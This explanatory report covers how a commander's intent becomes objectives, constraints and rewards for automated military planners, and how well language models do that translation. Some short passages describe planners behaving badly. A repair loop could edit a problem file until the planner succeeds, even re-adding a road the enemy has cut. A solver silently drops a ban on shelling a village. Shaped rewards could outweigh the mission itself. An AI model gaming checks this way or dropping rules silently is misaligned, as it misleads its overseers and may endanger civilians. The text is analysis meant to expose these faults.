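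Estimates almost never tie exactly, so a plan with a 0.751 chance of holding the bridge beats one with 0.750, even if it leads to twice as many casualties. A tolerance helps because the planner can keep every plan within, say, 0.2 of the best chance and then compare those plans on the force they keep. A and B are both within this tolerance, and the planner chooses B because it keeps more force. Someone has to choose the tolerance, so the objective again depends on a chosen number.

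Putting one goal strictly first can make another much worse, as happened when Ceyhan's program was used on real data from a food-delivery company, with 449 orders and 284 couriers. When the user asked the program to minimise pickup delay, it gave that goal strict priority. The resulting plan had no pickup delay but 2,034 minutes of delivery delay, summed over all the orders. The user then asked for a balanced solution, and equal weights gave 4 minutes of pickup delay and 368 minutes of delivery delay. A manager who said "minimise pickup delay" would probably not have wanted the first plan, although the company's solver doesn't guarantee the best solution, so a better plan with no pickup delay may exist.

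Planners that learn from reward face a further difficulty with strict orderings. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that when a designer merges several rewards into a single number given at each step, the result can reproduce only a weighted sum of them. Apart from trivial cases, it cannot express strict orderings, thresholds or rules that maximise the worst-performing measure.

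Their standard is demanding because the single reward must rank all policies in the same order as the original objective. If it only had to rank one chosen policy highest, a suitable reward would exist for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter test because learning programs seldom find the best policy in a complex setting, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters. That seems right for military problems, which are very complex. The theorem doesn't limit a search-based planner that scores whole plans, because the planner's objective need not be a sum of step-by-step rewards.

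### The set of undominated plans

The planner can also leave the trade-off to the commander. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A plan with a 0.70 chance of holding the bridge and 0.80 of the force kept is worse than B on both measures, so B dominates it and the planner can discard it. None of A, B and C dominates another, so the planner returns all three and the commander chooses after seeing how each performs on every measure.

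Reviewing every undominated plan works well when there are only three. Ceyhan also tested knapsack problems, which ask what to pack under a weight limit. Those with two objectives had about 160 undominated solutions on average, and those with three had nearly 5,000. If a planner returned that many courses of action, nobody could read them all overnight.

*Interactive multi-objective path planning through a palette-based user interface*, by Shaikh, Goodrich and colleagues, describes one way to make the choice manageable. Their program, partly funded by the US Army, computes a set of undominated paths for a robot. The operator mixes "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely" on an on-screen palette, and the map highlights the path that best matches the mixture. The formula for "quickly" measures path length, the one for "stealthily" adds up the chance of an enemy seeing the robot at each point, and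 the one for "safely" measures distance from obstacles.

A soldier who asked for a safe route might have meant safe from the enemy. Shaikh and colleagues explain "safely" that way in their introduction, but then define it by distance from obstacles. The program rescales each measure by the best and worst paths on the list, so it can select a different path for the same mixture when the list changes. Shaikh and colleagues had not yet run a user study.

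Running a weighted sum many times with different weights can miss some undominated plans. Suppose there is also a plan D, which no other plan dominates, with a 0.82 chance of holding the bridge and 0.70 of the force kept. Its score is 0.70 + 0.12*w*. B beats D whenever *w* is below about 0.68, and A beats D whenever *w* is above about 0.56. Every weight falls in at least one of these ranges, so the weighted sum never selects D. Yet a commander who wanted at least a 0.8 chance of holding the bridge and as many survivors as possible would choose D, since it keeps 60 more soldiers than A.

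The reason becomes clear when each plan is plotted as a point, with the chance of holding the bridge on one axis and the share kept on the other. Choosing by weighted sum is like sliding a straight line in from the top right corner and stopping at the first point it touches, with the weight setting the line's slope. D lies just behind the line that joins A and B, so at any slope the sliding line reaches A or B first. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) notes that if the whole frontier bends inwards like this, only its extreme points can be chosen. A small change in the weight would then move the recommendation from all-out assault to extreme caution, with nothing in between.

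Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*, give the example of a robot that has to balance a short route against distance from obstacles. A sensible path runs between the obstacles, and no choice of weights makes a weighted sum return it. They use a weighted maximum instead, in which the planner minimises the larger of the weighted costs:

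Score to minimise = max(*w*₁ × cost₁, *w*₂ × cost₂)

In the bridge example, we can measure each plan by its shortfalls from certainty of holding the bridge and from a full-strength battalion. Plan D has shortfalls of 0.18 and 0.30. With weights of 0.625 and 0.375, D wins because its larger weighted shortfall is 0.11, compared with 0.15 for A, 0.16 for B and 0.56 for waiting. Every undominated plan is a winner under this rule for some choice of weights.

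The disadvantage of the weighted maximum is computing time. For a robot on a network of routes, a program can find the best weighted sum quickly, but finding the best weighted maximum is NP-hard, so exact methods may be too slow to use on large maps. Kalavadia and colleagues offer a search that does not guarantee an exact answer, but in their simulations it found paths about as good as those of earlier weighted-maximum planners, 10 to 100 times faster. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) avoids repeated runs by keeping all the undominated paths in a single search.

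### Averages and thresholds

Each number in the table summarises many possible outcomes, and the choice of summary can change which policy the planner selects. The expected value is the average outcome, weighted by probability. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. A planner that maximises expected value chooses the gamble, which averages 5.5, while one that maximises the chance of earning at least 5 chooses the reliable policy.

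The share of force kept is such an average. Plan B's 0.85 could mean that the battalion nearly always ends up with about 85 per cent of its strength. It could also mean that the battalion keeps 95 per cent four times in five and 45 per cent the fifth time, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 is also 0.85. If the battalion needs 70 per cent to take on another task, the steady version of B leaves it fit and the erratic version ruins it one time in five. A probability threshold can separate them:

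P(share kept ≥ 0.70) ≥ 0.90

Averages suit decisions that a force repeats, such as routing hundreds of supply convoys, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out. They suit a battalion's single attack on this bridge less well. A threshold's weakness is that it ignores the size of a miss, so ending at 69 per cent strength counts the same as losing everyone. A target that is too ambitious can even encourage gambling, because if the target in Skalse and Abate's example rises from 5 to 6, the guaranteed option has no chance of meeting it.

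An objective can also use a curve that flattens as results improve, so that going from 50 to 60 per cent strength is worth more than going from 90 to 100. This makes the planner cautious without setting a hard threshold. However, Skalse and Abate found that a reward given at each step cannot express such a curve when the curve applies to the total.

### Preferences without numbers

A commander's intent often ranks goals without saying how much more one matters than another. Siler and Cox's *Generating Plans for Qualitative Goal Preferences* gives such statements as a reason for building a planner that works from incomplete rankings. The user says that some goals matter more than others and leaves the rest uncompared. To compare two plans, the planner ignores the goals that both achieve. The first plan is better if every goal that only the second achieves ranks below some goal that only the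 first achieves.

Suppose the commander ranks taking the bridge above both keeping the reserve uncommitted and saving artillery ammunition. A plan that only takes the bridge then beats a plan that achieves both of the other goals. If a third plan only saves ammunition and a fourth only keeps the reserve uncommitted, the program can't compare them, because the commander hasn't ranked those two goals against each other. He may not mind which he gets, or he may have a preference he hasn't stated. Siler and Cox want the program to list the candidate plans and ask him which he prefers.

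One experiment tested how quickly extra preferences narrow the choice. A simulated truck had ten packages to deliver among ten locations, but only 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the fuel needed to deliver them all. The program found every best achievable set of deliveries, first with no preferences and then with increasingly many comparisons between packages, up to a complete ranking of all ten. The number of best sets fell roughly linearly as comparisons were added. With a complete ranking, only one set remained because the rule had become a strict ordering.

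A commander who makes only two of nine possible comparisons will still leave the planner with many candidate plans. Siler and Cox acknowledge that this may be too slow when the human says little, as in a short statement of intent. But they removed comparisons from the ranking at random. A program that asked only about goals on which the remaining plans differ could probably rule out plans with fewer questions.

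The method avoids false precision and uses what the commander wrote. Its main fault, which it shares with strict ordering, is that no number of lesser goals can outweigh a greater one. It also treats each goal as either achieved or not, unless the designer adds scores, so a plan with a one-in-ten chance of taking the bridge needs separate handling.

### One currency for every goal

The wartime analysts who converted U-boat delays into merchant ships saved were using a common currency. Bride, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *GRAVITAS*, apply the idea to every resource and goal of an underwater survey vehicle, in work that involved Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. Their planner maximises a single quantity, which in simplified form is

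*Λ* = (sum of rewards for goals achieved) − (sum of converted resource costs)

Each resource has a function that converts the amount used into units of *Λ*. The function can be a straight line, or a curve on which each additional unit of energy adds more *Λ* than the last. The designers chose this form because their search software could optimise only one quantity at a time. They also expected the idea of pricing resources to be familiar from everyday life.

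If the reward for reaching a survey point is smaller than the penalty for the energy used to get there, the planner visits no survey points. Bride and colleagues also wanted the vehicle's return to matter more than its survey, so they made the reward for reaching the recovery position far larger than all the survey rewards combined. This enforces a strict priority within a sum. The designer can calculate how large the recovery reward has to be because the number of survey points is known and limited.

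In one simulated mission, the vehicle had 60,000 units of energy and three areas to survey, worth 22,807, 51,918 and 31,313 units of reward. A strong current during the first survey raised its energy use from an expected 14,400 to 23,284. The planner calculated that it could no longer finish all three areas, so it dropped one and went on to the more rewarding of the two remaining. Replanning took about a second. A fixed plan to survey all three would have run short of energy, so a common unit of reward was useful here. A person had to set the reward values, and one run can't show whether 51,918 was the right value for an area.

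An exchange rate that seems reasonable for small changes can become absurd for large ones. At the break-even rate between plans A and B, one percentage point of chance of success is worth ten soldiers. Applied over the full range from 0% to 100%, that rate values the bridge at 1,000 soldiers, but the battalion has only 600. A curved conversion function can correct this, but the commander then has to approve a curve instead of a number.

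Bride and colleagues made visits to certain critical positions compulsory, even if this worsened *Λ*. They also checked that their example model could not produce a plan in which the vehicle hit an obstacle, ran out of battery or surfaced close to a hostile vessel. A military planner would probably also need to combine goals that can be traded off with rules that cannot be broken.

### Scoring the purpose of the bridge

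The battalion is taking the bridge so that the brigade can cross, and for that the bridge must be both held and usable. If the two are independent, meaning that knowing one tells the planner nothing about the other, their chances multiply:

- Plan A: 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45
- Plan B: 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675
- Plan C: 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095

Plan B leads clearly. The two events are probably not independent, because defenders who are about to lose a bridge have a good reason to blow it up. But B still leads however the events are linked, because the chance of both is between 0.65 and 0.75 for plan B, compared with 0.40 to 0.50 for plan A and 0.05 to 0.10 for waiting.

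The weighted sum of the first two measures also chose B when *w* was between 0.1875 and 0.625, but only because B keeps more soldiers than A. Suppose a scout reports that the enemy has wired the bridge for demolition in a way that defeats plan B. The report would not change B's weighted score at any *w*, because the sum omits the third measure.

Adding the third measure improves the weighted sum, but a sum is still the wrong structure because it lets a high score on one measure make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, plan B scores 0.83, waiting scores 0.68 and plan A scores 0.67. Waiting beats plan A because it gets a nearly perfect score for keeping the bridge usable, even though the enemy will probably still hold it. When the purpose requires two things at once, the objective should measure the probability of achieving both.

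### Which words suit which form

Phrases in an intent give some guidance about the form, but a translator should treat them as prompts for a question to the commander.

| Phrase | Form to try first | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| "At all costs" | Strict ordering, with this goal first and legal limits as constraints | What loss would make you stop? |
| "If possible" | A small weight, a mild penalty or a tie-breaker | What would you give up for it? |
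| "No more than" | Hard constraint | On average, or with what probability? |
| "Priority to" | Strict ordering or a larger weight | Could a big loss on the other goal outweigh a small gain on this one? |
| "So that" | The chance of achieving the purpose, with all its conditions together | What else has to be true? |

People are least likely to mean "at all costs" literally. Taken literally, it would make the planner choose plan A even if A were only a tenth of a percentage point more likely to hold the bridge. "If possible" should never become a constraint, because the planner would then reject every plan that falls short, however good it is otherwise. "No more than 20 per cent losses" is incomplete when losses are uncertain, because the erratic version of plan B meets the limit on average but far exceeds it one time in five.

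In a commander's intent, "priority to" can mean either a strict ordering or a weighted trade-off. A commander who gives one company priority for artillery support usually means that the artillery should answer its requests first, which is a strict ordering. If he gives speed priority over casualties, he is unlikely to mean that he would accept any number of casualties to save a minute, so the objective needs a weight to trade one against the other. If he can't settle on a weight, the staff can look for a plan that does well across the range of weights he finds plausible.

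Ceyhan's delivery experiment suggests that a program may choose the wrong form even when the request is fairly clear. The user asked it to minimise delivery delay further and report the lowest achievable delay. The program used a weighted sum with a weight of 0.8 on delivery delay, then raised the weight to 0.9 when the user repeated the request. It switched to a strict ordering only after the user named that method. The user could see the mistake because the program displayed its chosen form and weights.

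A reasonable first objective for the battalion's intent combines several forms. The planner maximises the chance that the bridge is both held and usable at 06:00, subject to at least a 0.90 chance of keeping 70 per cent of the force and no fire into the village. Plan A fails the force condition because it keeps only 60 per cent on average, and any plan that met the condition would keep at least 0.9 × 0.70 = 63 per cent. If B's losses are steady, B meets the conditions and the planner chooses it. If they are erratic, B fails too and only waiting is left, so the commander has to decide whether to relax the limit on losses or give up the bridge.

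## Using language models to extract goals and constraints

In the bridge example, a person read the intent, chose what to measure and picked the form of the objective. Several research groups have tried to have language models do this work. Some of the most direct attempts use the board game Risk, in which players place armies on a map and fight over territory. A game is convenient because researchers can collect hundreds of written strategies, each paired with the plan its author had in mind.

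### A thousand strategies for Risk

Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues (2023) made the first full attempt in *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language*. Their work is now mostly of historical interest, but later work still uses its data. They collected 1,053 strategies from 230 people recruited online. Each player saw a map of 21 territories in five continents, where two opponents had already placed their troops. The player placed 14 troops, filled in a form about goals and constraints, and then described the strategy in their own words. The descriptions averaged 99 words, which is within the range of real intent statements.

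The form listed six goals: surround enemy territories, occupy as many countries as possible, keep troops close together, fight as many battles as possible, fortify the borders of one's continents, and fight opponents one at a time. Players rated each goal from −100 (pursuing it would wreck the strategy) to 100 (it was essential). They also gave three to eight constraints by completing templates such as "I must have troops on (continent)". A completed form therefore provides a signed weight for every goal and a list of hard limits, which is close to what a planner needs.

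The task for the program was to reconstruct the form from the description. Tambwekar and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards. It doesn't write an answer. It reads the description and the list of troop placements, computes a separate set of numbers for each goal and constraint, and passes each set to a small classifier. For a goal, the classifier chooses one of five equal bands on the scale, the lowest running from −100 to −60. Training minimises

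loss = *α* × (cross-entropy) + (1 − *α*) × (squared error)

where *α* sets the balance between the two terms. Cross-entropy penalises the model for giving the right band a low probability, and squared error makes a distant band worse than a neighbouring one.

Constraints need different treatment because their order doesn't matter. Suppose a player gave constraints A, B and C and left the fourth slot blank, and the model predicts C, blank, B, D. A slot-by-slot comparison would mark every prediction wrong, although three of the four are right. Training therefore moves gradually to a loss that first finds the order in which the predictions fit best. Because a thousand examples is not many, training also used 4,000 artificial strategies that a program wrote from templates.

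The final test used 30 strategies new to the model. For comparison, 114 people recruited online took a short tutorial and filled in the form for three strategies each. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, received the same instructions and one worked example.

| Reader | Goals correct, of 6 | Constraints correct, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 2.76 | 5.53 |
| Human readers | 1.87 | 4.28 |
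| GPT-3.5 | 2.10 | 3.80 |

The trained model did significantly better than both the people and GPT-3.5, but all the scores were low. Guessing at random among five bands would get 1.2 goals right on average, so the human readers were not far above chance. They were amateurs with a few minutes' training, so a staff officer who knew the commander might do much better. The scores for constraints probably include slots that a reader correctly left blank, since players gave only 5.62 constraints on average.

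Tambwekar and colleagues think the goals were harder because people use the scale differently. Two players who care equally about keeping their troops together might rate that goal 50 and 80, which fall into different bands, and then describe it in the same words. Constraints mostly concern named continents and numbers of troops, which a description often mentions outright. Consistent with this explanation, their improvements to the model raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points for constraints but only 1.5 for goals. This is a problem for translation because a weighted objective depends on the numbers that readers recovered worst. A rating of 80 for "keep troops close together" also has no unit, so it doesn't give an exchange rate between goals that anyone could check.

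The study's main limitation is that players completed the form before they wrote the description, and the instructions encouraged them to mention what they had entered. Their descriptions therefore probably use the form's vocabulary more than a commander's would. The researchers also edited some responses when a goal or constraint appeared in only one of the two. Both the procedure and the edits make the descriptions easier to translate than real ones.

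Another problem is that the model's input included the troop placements. In Risk, these placements are the plan, which a real planner would have to produce from the intent. Without them, though, the model's accuracy fell only slightly, from 68.2 to 65.3 per cent on constraints and by about one point on goals.

### Constraints that prune a search

Tambwekar and colleagues did not connect their translator to a planner, but two of them later joined a project that did. *Constraints-of-Thought* (Alrashedy, Srihari and colleagues, October 2025, since revised) starts from a weakness of "chain of thought", in which a language model reasons in writing before it answers. The model may write that it will defend the Red continent and then put its troops elsewhere, because nothing forces the plan to follow the reasoning.

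Their method replaces free reasoning with pairs. Each pair has an intent in plain language, such as reinforcing a border to deter an enemy, and a constraint that a program can test, such as placing five troops on territory A. The pairs then steer a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible action sequences and spends most of its effort on the branches that have scored well so far. The procedure runs as follows:

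1. The language model reads the strategy and the map and writes a list of pairs. A checker throws out pairs that are incomplete or impossible.
2. The search makes one trial run for each constraint. In each run it moves down the tree, choosing the action with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(ln(1 + *N*)/(1 + *n*)) + *b* log *P*. Here *Q* is the action's average score so far, *N* counts visits to the current position, *n* counts the times the search has tried this action, and *P* is the probability the language model gives it. The constants *c* and *b* set how much the last two terms matter.
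3. When the run reaches the end of a branch, the language model proposes new actions. The program discards those that break the current constraint before they enter the tree.
4. The program scores the resulting position and passes the score back up the branch.
5. After the last run, the program takes the best path and deletes any action that the constraints do not support. It doesn't replace what it deletes, so the plan may have gaps.

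A strategy with five constraints gets only five runs, which is very few for this kind of search. The language model's proposals therefore do much of the work. For the troop placements in Risk, the score in step 4 is

*V* = Σ *w*ᵢ*g*ᵢ − *λ* Σ *c*ₘ

The six *g*ᵢ are the goals from the 2023 form. The program now calculates each one from the map as a number between 0 and 1. "Fight as many battles as possible", for example, becomes the share of troops next to an enemy. The weights *w*ᵢ are zero or positive. Each of the nine *c*ₘ is 1 if the placement breaks a constraint of type *m* and 0 otherwise, and *λ* is so large that one violation outweighs all the goals together.

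Alrashedy and colleagues compared the program's placements with those of the players who wrote the strategies. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one arrangement of troops into the other, so a lower distance means a closer match.

| Method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search with pairs | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Chain of thought | 0.54 | 0.56 |
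| Direct prompting | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Pairs without tree search | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Tree search without pairs | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| LLMFP | 0.81 | 1.08 |

Tree search with pairs came closest to the players for all six language models tested. But its lead over chain of thought was small for both models in the table, and its lead over direct prompting fell from 0.09 with GPT-4.1 to 0.04 with GPT-5.2. The combination matters, since pairs alone did no better than direct prompting and search alone did much worse.

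LLMFP, an earlier method in which the language model writes a formal optimisation problem for a solver, did worst with five of the six models. The translation may have lost information from the description. The players may also not have been optimising anything, in which case a solver would move away from their placements even with a faithful objective. The distance only measures agreement with one amateur's choice, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

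On 200 examples with GPT-4.1, removing the plain-language intents raised the distance from 0.51 to 0.53, removing the constraints raised it to 0.52, and removing both raised it to 0.79. Either one alone therefore worked almost as well as both together, which weakens the paper's main claim that executable constraints are what improves the plan. A separate test on 100 examples supports the claim better. Applying the constraints during the search instead of afterwards cut the distance from 0.86 to 0.75 and the running time from 13.6 to 9.8 seconds.

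Alrashedy and colleagues describe three ways the method fails in Risk. The language model may extract a constraint that names the wrong territory or one so strict that it rules out good moves, or the player's description may be too vague to yield a complete set of constraints. In one example of an over-strict constraint, a player called the yellow continent a base from which to reach any country and said that red was where the game would end. The player had spread the 14 troops over five territories in four continents, but the program put all 14 on one yellow territory.

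The program's answer is poor, but the description never mentioned the other three continents, and a human reader might well have made the same mistake. In a random sample of 100 cases, most errors came from ambiguous descriptions or goals the player had not fully stated. Better extraction cannot recover information missing from the description.

The method still worked fairly well when the researchers replaced the troop counts in up to 30 per cent of the constraints with incorrect ones; the placements got worse only gradually. They did not run this test with wrong continents or missing goals, which would probably matter more to a commander.

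### What users noticed

Alrashedy and colleagues also asked 18 people, with an average age of about 22, to play Risk with three versions of the planner. One version followed the player's stated intent, one ignored it and tried only to win, and one deliberately worked against it. Players rated each version on a seven-point scale for alignment with their strategy, transparency, usability and trust.

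The version that followed the intent scored significantly higher than the other two on all four measures. This suggests that people notice and like a planner that does what they asked. It is weaker evidence for the pairs, because the study did not test another way of following the intent, such as direct prompting.

The players' alignment ratings did not differ significantly between the planner that ignored them and the one that opposed them (*p* = 0.81). With only 18 people, the study could have missed a real difference, but the effect sizes suggest that the opposing planner scored slightly higher, if anything. A commander who dislikes a plan may therefore be unable to tell whether the planner has given her intent too little weight or reversed part of it, which a single wrong sign in the objective can do. She would need to correct these two faults differently.

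### Weights that cannot be negative

The 2023 form accepts negative ratings, so a player who wants to avoid fighting can rate "fight as many battles as possible" at −80. In the later objective *V*, the lowest weight is zero, which can express only that the player doesn't care how many battles there are. The sample strategy that Tambwekar and colleagues used to teach the task came from a player who was not keen on getting into battles.

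Suppose a player rates occupying countries at 60 and fighting battles at −80, and the planner has to choose between two placements with these invented scores:

| Placement | Countries occupied | Troops next to an enemy | Score with weights 0.6 and −0.8 | Score with weights 0.6 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.34 | 0.30 |
| Withdrawn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

With the negative weight, the planner keeps most of the troops away from the enemy, as the player wanted, but with a weight of zero it puts 80 per cent of them next to an enemy to gain a little territory. None of the nine constraint types limits the number of battles, so the penalty term can't correct this.

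The designer can fix this by allowing negative weights or by adding a reversed goal that measures the share of troops away from the enemy. The two fixes are equivalent, because −0.8*g* equals 0.8(1 − *g*) − 0.8, and subtracting a constant from every plan's score does not change their ranking. The fault may do less harm than the example suggests, since the language model also receives the description and can write constraints that reflect it. But the score would still favour the wrong placement whenever both placements met the constraints.

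### Keeping as many constraints as possible

Alrashedy and colleagues also built a more conventional planner for comparison. A language model uses the description to select the constraints that apply and set the weights. A solver then finds every placement that meets the constraints and picks the one with the highest weighted sum of goals. The planner matched the players' placements with 62.8 per cent accuracy.

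When no placement meets all the constraints, the program keeps the largest set it can satisfy together and drops the rest. This rule does not account for how important each constraint is. That may be harmless in Risk, because no constraint in the game protects anyone's life.

In the bridge example, suppose the translator has extracted four constraints: hold the bridge by 06:00, keep at least 70 per cent of the battalion, leave one company in reserve, and do not fire into the village. If the battalion shells the village, it can meet the first three. If it doesn't, it will miss the deadline and have to commit the reserve. The program keeps the largest set of constraints that can be met together, so it drops the ban on shelling the village, whereas the commander would have given up the deadline and the reserve.

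The objective *V* has the same fault, since it subtracts the same *λ* for every violation. If every available plan breaks something, the plan that breaks the fewest constraints wins. A military version would need to mark some constraints as mandatory and let the commander rank the others. It should also report conflicts instead of resolving them silently, because contradictory constraints can mean either that the commander has asked for the impossible or that the language model has misread the order.

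### Planning languages

The Risk form limits a translator to six goals and nine types of constraint, and a commander's purpose may not fit any of them. A more general approach is to have the language model write in a formal language (one with exact rules of grammar and meaning) that an existing planner can read. The planner rejects text with a syntactic error because it breaks the grammar. But text with a semantic error is valid but has the wrong meaning, so the planner solves the wrong problem.

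PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, is the standard language for search-based planners. A domain file lists the types of object, the facts that can be true of them, and the actions with their preconditions and effects. A problem file gives the particular objects, the starting situation and the goal. The goal for the bridge could be

(and (held bridge) (usable bridge))

If the language model wrote only (held bridge), the planner would accept it without complaint.

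Language models translate short goals well when an expert has already written the domain file. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models from mid-2025 on 90 informal goals written by employees of their company. About half the goals were for video games and the rest were for standard planning problems. The models translated between 92 and 96 per cent of the goals correctly.

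Of the 90 goals, 45 were impossible to express with the facts in the domain file, and the correct response was to report this. Each model still wrote a formal goal for between two and four of them. An earlier version of the instructions had produced many more such errors, and Balyo and colleagues reduced them by giving the models a list of reasons why a goal might be inexpressible. This may be the part of the study most useful to the military. If the domain file has no fact for a bridge's condition, the translator should flag "so that the brigade can cross" as inexpressible instead of writing the nearest goal it can.

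Results are much worse on other tests. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), more than 96 per cent of the PDDL that language models write is grammatical, but only 25 to 34 per cent has the right meaning on the Planetarium benchmark. Balyo and colleagues probably got better results partly because they gave the model less to do. They asked only for the goal and took the starting situation from the game itself.

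*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to write the whole problem file. A small model, Llama 3.1-8B, wrote grammatical files 76.3 per cent of the time, but a planner could solve only 9.7 per cent of those. In a typical failure, the file lists the package, the truck and the destination but omits the road between two places, so the truck can't move. After further training on examples, 80.1 per cent of the model's grammatical files were solvable. Returning the planner's error messages to the model for repair raised this to 80.7 per cent.

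The planner's feedback reveals errors that make a problem unsolvable, but not a missing goal, which usually makes a problem easier to solve. Repair is also risky in military planning because "no plan exists" is sometimes the correct answer. If the enemy has cut the only road, a program that keeps editing the file until the planner succeeds might add the road back to the file.

### Temporal logic

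Orders often concern timing, which a plain goal doesn't express. Linear temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, and some control programs can turn a formula in it into behaviour that is guaranteed to satisfy the formula. The guarantee covers only what the formula says, and small differences matter. Here are three attempts at "seize the bridge by dawn":

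- *Eventually (held and usable)* allows the battalion to take the bridge next week.
- *Not dawn until (held and usable)* sets a deadline, but the battalion can take the bridge at four and lose it again at five.
- *Always (if dawn, then held and usable)* requires the battalion to have a working bridge at dawn, provided that "dawn" is true only at 06:00.

All three are grammatical, and a hurried reader could approve any of them.

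Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, measured how often language models get such formulas right. They generated 1,475 random formulas, turned each into English, and had language models paraphrase the results. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.7 recovered an equivalent formula 68 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 63 per cent. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex, for instance when one "until" was nested inside another. The length of the English sentence mattered much less, so a short statement of intent can still be hard to translate.

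These figures may be too pessimistic, because random formulas are often stranger than anything a commander would write. Some paraphrases were also faulty. The researchers reviewed the ones every model had failed on and rewrote 29 per cent of all the paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten points.

In a more realistic test, Claude Opus 4.7 translated instructions for a robot moving among coloured regions, and its success rate dropped to 48 per cent. This test also required grounding, which means linking words to things in the planner's model. In a commander's intent, for example, "the bridge" has to refer to one particular bridge, and "held" to a condition the program can test. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) had already found a severe drop in accuracy when models had to ground their formulas.

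Bayat and colleagues obtained a working controller for 97 per cent of the correct formulas that their software supported, and every one of these controllers satisfied its formula. Because success depended mainly on the translation, their system turns each formula back into English and asks the user to confirm it before building a controller.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) shows that grammatical formulas often have the wrong meaning. Of the formulas its translator produced, 93.7 per cent were grammatical, but only 27.8 per cent had the intended meaning. The best of the older general-purpose models reached 15.4 per cent on the same test. These results are not comparable with those of Bayat and colleagues, who used different sentences.

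### Optimisation programs

Formal goals and temporal formulas define which plans succeed, but representing a commander's trade-offs also requires an objective function. A language model can provide one by writing an optimisation program with variables, constraints and a quantity to maximise. In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such programs for a set of industrial problems. More of its errors were semantic than syntactic. When the model reviewed its own work three times, it corrected 66.7 per cent of the syntactic errors but only 21.4 per cent of the semantic ones. A program with a semantic error can still run and return a number, without a crash to alert the model to the mistake.

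Their remedy is a second model that scores how well a program matches the problem description. It is trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs, and the researchers made some of the incorrect ones by planting a mistake in a correct program. If a program scores low, the system searches again, starting with the general approach, then the equations, then the code. With a small language model, this raised accuracy on the industrial problems from 47.6 to 64.3 per cent, and on another difficult set from 44.4 to 66.7 per cent. The paper also reports 72.2 per cent for that second set, but this counts a problem as solved if any of several attempts is right, and a commander would have to know which attempt that was.

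Even these figures may overstate accuracy, because the usual test counts a program as correct if it finds the same best value as the reference answer, and a wrong program can do that by luck. Similarly, in the bridge example, a weighted sum that ignored the bridge's condition still picked plan B. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared the formulas themselves on 100 problems, and their method again did better than the strongest competing method. *NLData2Opt* (2026) likewise reports that many generated programs run but give the wrong solution.

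Other work has classified the mistakes. Of the general formulation errors in *AlphaOPT* (2025), two-thirds were in defining variables, 17 per cent in constraints, and 12 per cent in units, such as hours entered as minutes. The catalogue in *OptArgus* (2026) includes variables with the wrong sign, misread rules, and confusion between having enough of a resource and having enough time to use it. The last error could produce a supply plan in which the battalion has enough trucks to carry all its ammunition but not enough time to make the trips before dawn.

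### Leaving gaps visible

Most of these systems ask the language model for a complete specification at once, which makes it more likely to fill gaps with guesses. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a planner for spacecraft that have to meet in orbit, instead has the language model first turn the operator's command into a partial specification. Later stages identify the missing details and fill them in before the program computes a trajectory. The same structure would suit a commander's intent, where the program could leave the accepted risk blank until someone asked the commander. However, a default value would hide a gap just as well as a guess, so the program should list every value that did not come from the order.

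The commander could also write in a restricted language from the start. *ORTAC+* (Bonhomme and Dufour, 2023) describes one designed for officers in the field, with built-in terms for tactical missions and a fixed translation into PDDL. Because the translation is fixed, an officer who knows the language can predict what the planner will receive. However, officers have to learn the language and can only ask for what its designers included. A language model could write a first draft in such a language, and the officer could correct it without reading PDDL.

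## Writing a mission as a reward for a learning planner

A formal goal separates plans that succeed from plans that fail, which is enough for a search-based planner. A planner that learns by trial and error improves by comparing the rewards that follow its actions, so someone has to write the mission as a reward function. The planner then tries to maximise the total

*G* = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

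where *r*₁ is the reward for the first step and *γ*, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The lower it is, the less later rewards count.

The most faithful reward for a mission is often a single value given at the end, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. But an untrained program acts more or less at random, and a squad controlled this way will almost never destroy an enemy squad. Nearly every run therefore earns 0, which leaves the program with nothing to learn from. To address this, designers use reward shaping, which adds small intermediate rewards for things that usually lead to success, such as getting closer to the enemy.

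*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) argues that rewarding only the final result leads to poor exploration and unstable training. Its reward is a weighted sum of the result of the fight (0.3), the aircraft's position relative to the enemy (0.4) and a penalty for incoming missiles (0.3). Position has the largest weight, but a victory is worth 1,000 points before weighting, so it still adds 300 to the reward.

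An intermediate reward is a proxy measure, and the program receives it thousands of times for each mission it completes. Small errors in it can therefore add up to more than the reward for completing the mission.

### The AGAMOTTO reward table

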